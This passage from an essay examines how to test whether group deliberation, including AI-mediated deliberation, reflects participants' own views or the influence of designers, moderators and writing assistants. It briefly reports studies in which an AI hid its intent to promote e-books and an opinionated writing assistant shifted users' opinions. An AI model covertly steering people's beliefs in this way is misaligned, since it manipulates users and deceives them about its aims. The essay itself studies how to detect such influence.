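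One would expect that if people were discovering what they think, but also if the same machine were pushing every group the same way. To check for such a push, Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups moved further toward a position when the machine's statements leaned that way. They found no significant link, though the estimate was positive and fairly imprecise, so a modest effect remains possible. In another exploratory analysis, opinions also converged in rounds where a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, which suggests that mediation itself can bring people together. But the analysis doesn't establish that human mediators would have brought the forty groups to the same positions.

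A second mediator could reasonably give a different answer. Suppose five people rate two statements about pig farming from 0 to 10:

| | Four members | Fifth member | Total | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 9 each | 1 | 37 | 1 |
| Statement B | 7 each | 5 | 33 | 5 |

A mediator that maximizes total approval chooses A, and so would a ranked vote, since four of the five members prefer it. A mediator that tries to satisfy the unhappiest member chooses B. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that an earlier version of the system tried both kinds of rule and that a designer could adjust the rule to amplify minority voices.

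The number of rounds affects how much minority views count. In the 2024 experiments, the machine's first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, the same as the minority's average share of the group. After a round of criticism, the weight rose to 36%. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites two related criticisms. Palomo Hernández argues that the system's training data, goal and way of combining opinions all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. Volpe objects to making consensus the goal at all.

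Later systems could make the designer test much easier to run. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because human participants have limited time to read and write. Researchers could send a fresh copy of the schoolteacher's representative through each of the eight houses, which they cannot do with her. They would learn how the representative responds to each design, but the schoolteacher herself might respond differently. Representatives built on one model could also share its blind spots.

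### Features that should not matter

The order in which people consider moral cases can change their judgments, even when they are experts. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics to judge versions of the trolley problem. In one version, someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by flipping a switch that sends it toward one person, and in another, by pushing a hiker into its path. When the switch came first, 24% of all respondents rated the two acts as morally equal, compared with 45% when the push came first. The order affected philosophers no less than the other academics.

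The philosophers were also sensitive to wording. They chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster, and the researchers described the same outcomes either as people saved or as people dying. In the first case, 32% of philosophers chose the risky option, compared with 79% in the second.

Half the respondents were told to reflect, consider other ways of describing the case and wait at least 15 seconds. They took about twice as long on the trolley cases, but the order effects were no smaller. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems or said they already had stable views. Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, reports in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* that later studies have confirmed the order effects. These respondents reflected for only a minute or two, so the longer thought possible during a year in the house might still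 help.

General principles may be less vulnerable than judgments about cases, but the evidence conflicts. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), the order of the cases substantially changed which principles philosophers later endorsed. In the newer study, 59% of philosophers who saw the switch case first accepted that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect, compared with 62% of those who saw it second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

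An administrator can give participants the topics in different random orders, so that no single order determines the group's average, and compare the results to see how much the order matters. But the schoolteacher still hears the topics in one particular order, so her own view may depend on it even if the house's verdict doesn't.

Moderators' influence is harder to remove by randomization. In Dallas, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. This rules out clumsy steering, but people often miss skilful steering, as most of the shoppers did when an AI hid its intent to promote certain e-books. A better check would be to randomly assign moderators with known, opposing views and compare their groups. Automated moderators, which Fishkin and others study in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, would allow many more such comparisons.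 But if every group had the same automated moderator, comparing the groups would not reveal its bias.

The writing assistant is another feature to vary. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an AI writing assistant set to favour one side. The assistant changed the opinions people expressed, as rated by 500 independent judges, and what they said they believed in a survey afterward. If participants in the house write their final statements with an assistant, researchers should randomly assign them different assistants or none at all.

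Someone also has to decide which features are irrelevant. Nearly everyone would agree that the colour of the briefing folder should not affect a verdict on pigs. But one side would call a visit to a slaughterhouse emotional pressure and the other would call it evidence, as with the story of the sow in the crate. If the visit changes the verdict, both sides learn how much their disagreement matters, but not which of them is right. Designers should therefore list the features they consider irrelevant before the test begins, and have opponents agree to it.

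### Whether people with different values still differ

The houses could pass the designer test by indoctrinating everyone. If all eight designers used the same relentless methods to promote a ban, their participants would agree almost perfectly across houses. The values test can detect this, because indoctrination should bring people to the same conclusion whatever they cared about when they arrived.

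Suppose that before entering, participants rate the proposal from 0 to 100, and researchers fit a line to the results:

Final score = a + b × starting score

If b is 0, people end up with the same view wherever they started. If b is 1, they keep their original differences, and if it is above 1, they move further apart. The Colorado experiment resembles the last case, since the gap between the cities grew. In Dallas, the gap between the parties on refugees shrank from 3.75 to 2.33 points on a ten-point scale, so about 62% of it remained. Participants there were open to changing their minds but did not all come to the same view.

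The right value of b depends on the question. People who start with different guesses about how many dairies near the schoolteacher's town broke the rules should end up with the same number, so b should be close to 0 for that question. But many people would expect lasting disagreement about how to weigh a pig's suffering against a farmer's livelihood. Researchers could measure what people value separately from what they believe about farms, and look for lasting differences only among people who agree on the facts.

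How to interpret convergence depends on the disputed question of whether there are moral truths. If there are, people who deliberate well may converge because they are all getting closer to the same answer, and requiring them to keep disagreeing would penalize a good environment. The same convergence looks much more suspicious if there are no moral truths. The values test can't decide between these interpretations. It works best when everyone in a house converges on one contested question but not on others that seem equally hard, because the administrator then has to explain why that question was different.

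Passing the values test doesn't rule out manipulation by the administrator either. A skilled manipulator could tell farmers that a ban would protect small farms and tell religious participants that it follows from their faith. Or the administrator could move everyone by the same 10 points and leave most disagreements in place, which would change a but leave b at 1. Only a comparison with other designers would be likely to reveal this.

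### Asking again

When the protection ends, organizers can give participants the messages they missed, let them return to ordinary life, and ask some months later whether they still accept their conclusions. The answers can be hard to interpret, as they were after America in One Room, a weekend of deliberation. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* followed up about ten months later, scoring participants' views from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Their average on immigration fell from 4.34 before the weekend to 3.17 just after it, then rose to 4.01 by the follow-up. When participants were compared with people who had stayed at home, the lasting effects on policy views seemed to disappear.

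The researchers don't regard this as a failure, because they wanted to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. They point out that participants went home to their usual friends and news, and to an unusually bitter presidential campaign. So the later answers may reflect what participants really value without the weekend's influence, or they may reflect the campaign. Voting intentions make the results even harder to interpret, because a year after the weekend participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with about 4 points in the other group. The researchers found no sign that survey dropout explained the difference.

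People who still accept their conclusions may not know how they reached them. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), 160 people in a Swedish park rated their agreement with moral statements, including one on whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime. The researchers then asked them to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. A glued slip of paper had secretly reversed the meaning of two of the statements but left the ratings unchanged.

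Sixty-nine percent of the participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had just said. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing. Even when participants had given the most extreme ratings, they missed about a third of the reversals. Those who missed a change may still have had a real opinion, but held it loosely or trusted what appeared to be their own handwriting. Even so, an articulate defence of a conclusion is poor evidence that the speaker reached it herself. If the administrator's summary misstates what the schoolteacher concluded, she may defend the misstatement.

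She should therefore write down her view in her own words before she sees any summary or earlier answer. She should also be wary of liking a conclusion because she once chose it. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* notes that in a number of studies, people came to like options more after choosing them, though this finding is disputed.

A participant's refusal to endorse a conclusion is more informative than an endorsement. Suppose that 90% of people endorse a conclusion they reached by themselves, and 80% endorse one that the environment produced in them. If the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, an endorsement raises the probability that the conclusion is the person's own from 50% to only 53%, while a refusal lowers it to 33%. These numbers are invented, but refusals will be more informative whenever most people endorse their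 conclusions either way.

Organizers could make endorsement more demanding by giving participants, when they leave, the reports of all eight houses with the names removed, and time to question the people who wrote them. If the schoolteacher still prefers her own house's reasoning after hearing how 700 people in other houses disagreed, her endorsement means more than if she had only reread her own report. If many participants from different houses switch to the same report, that report is a better candidate for what they would all have concluded. The schoolteacher would still be judging the reports with whatever values her year in the house had given her.
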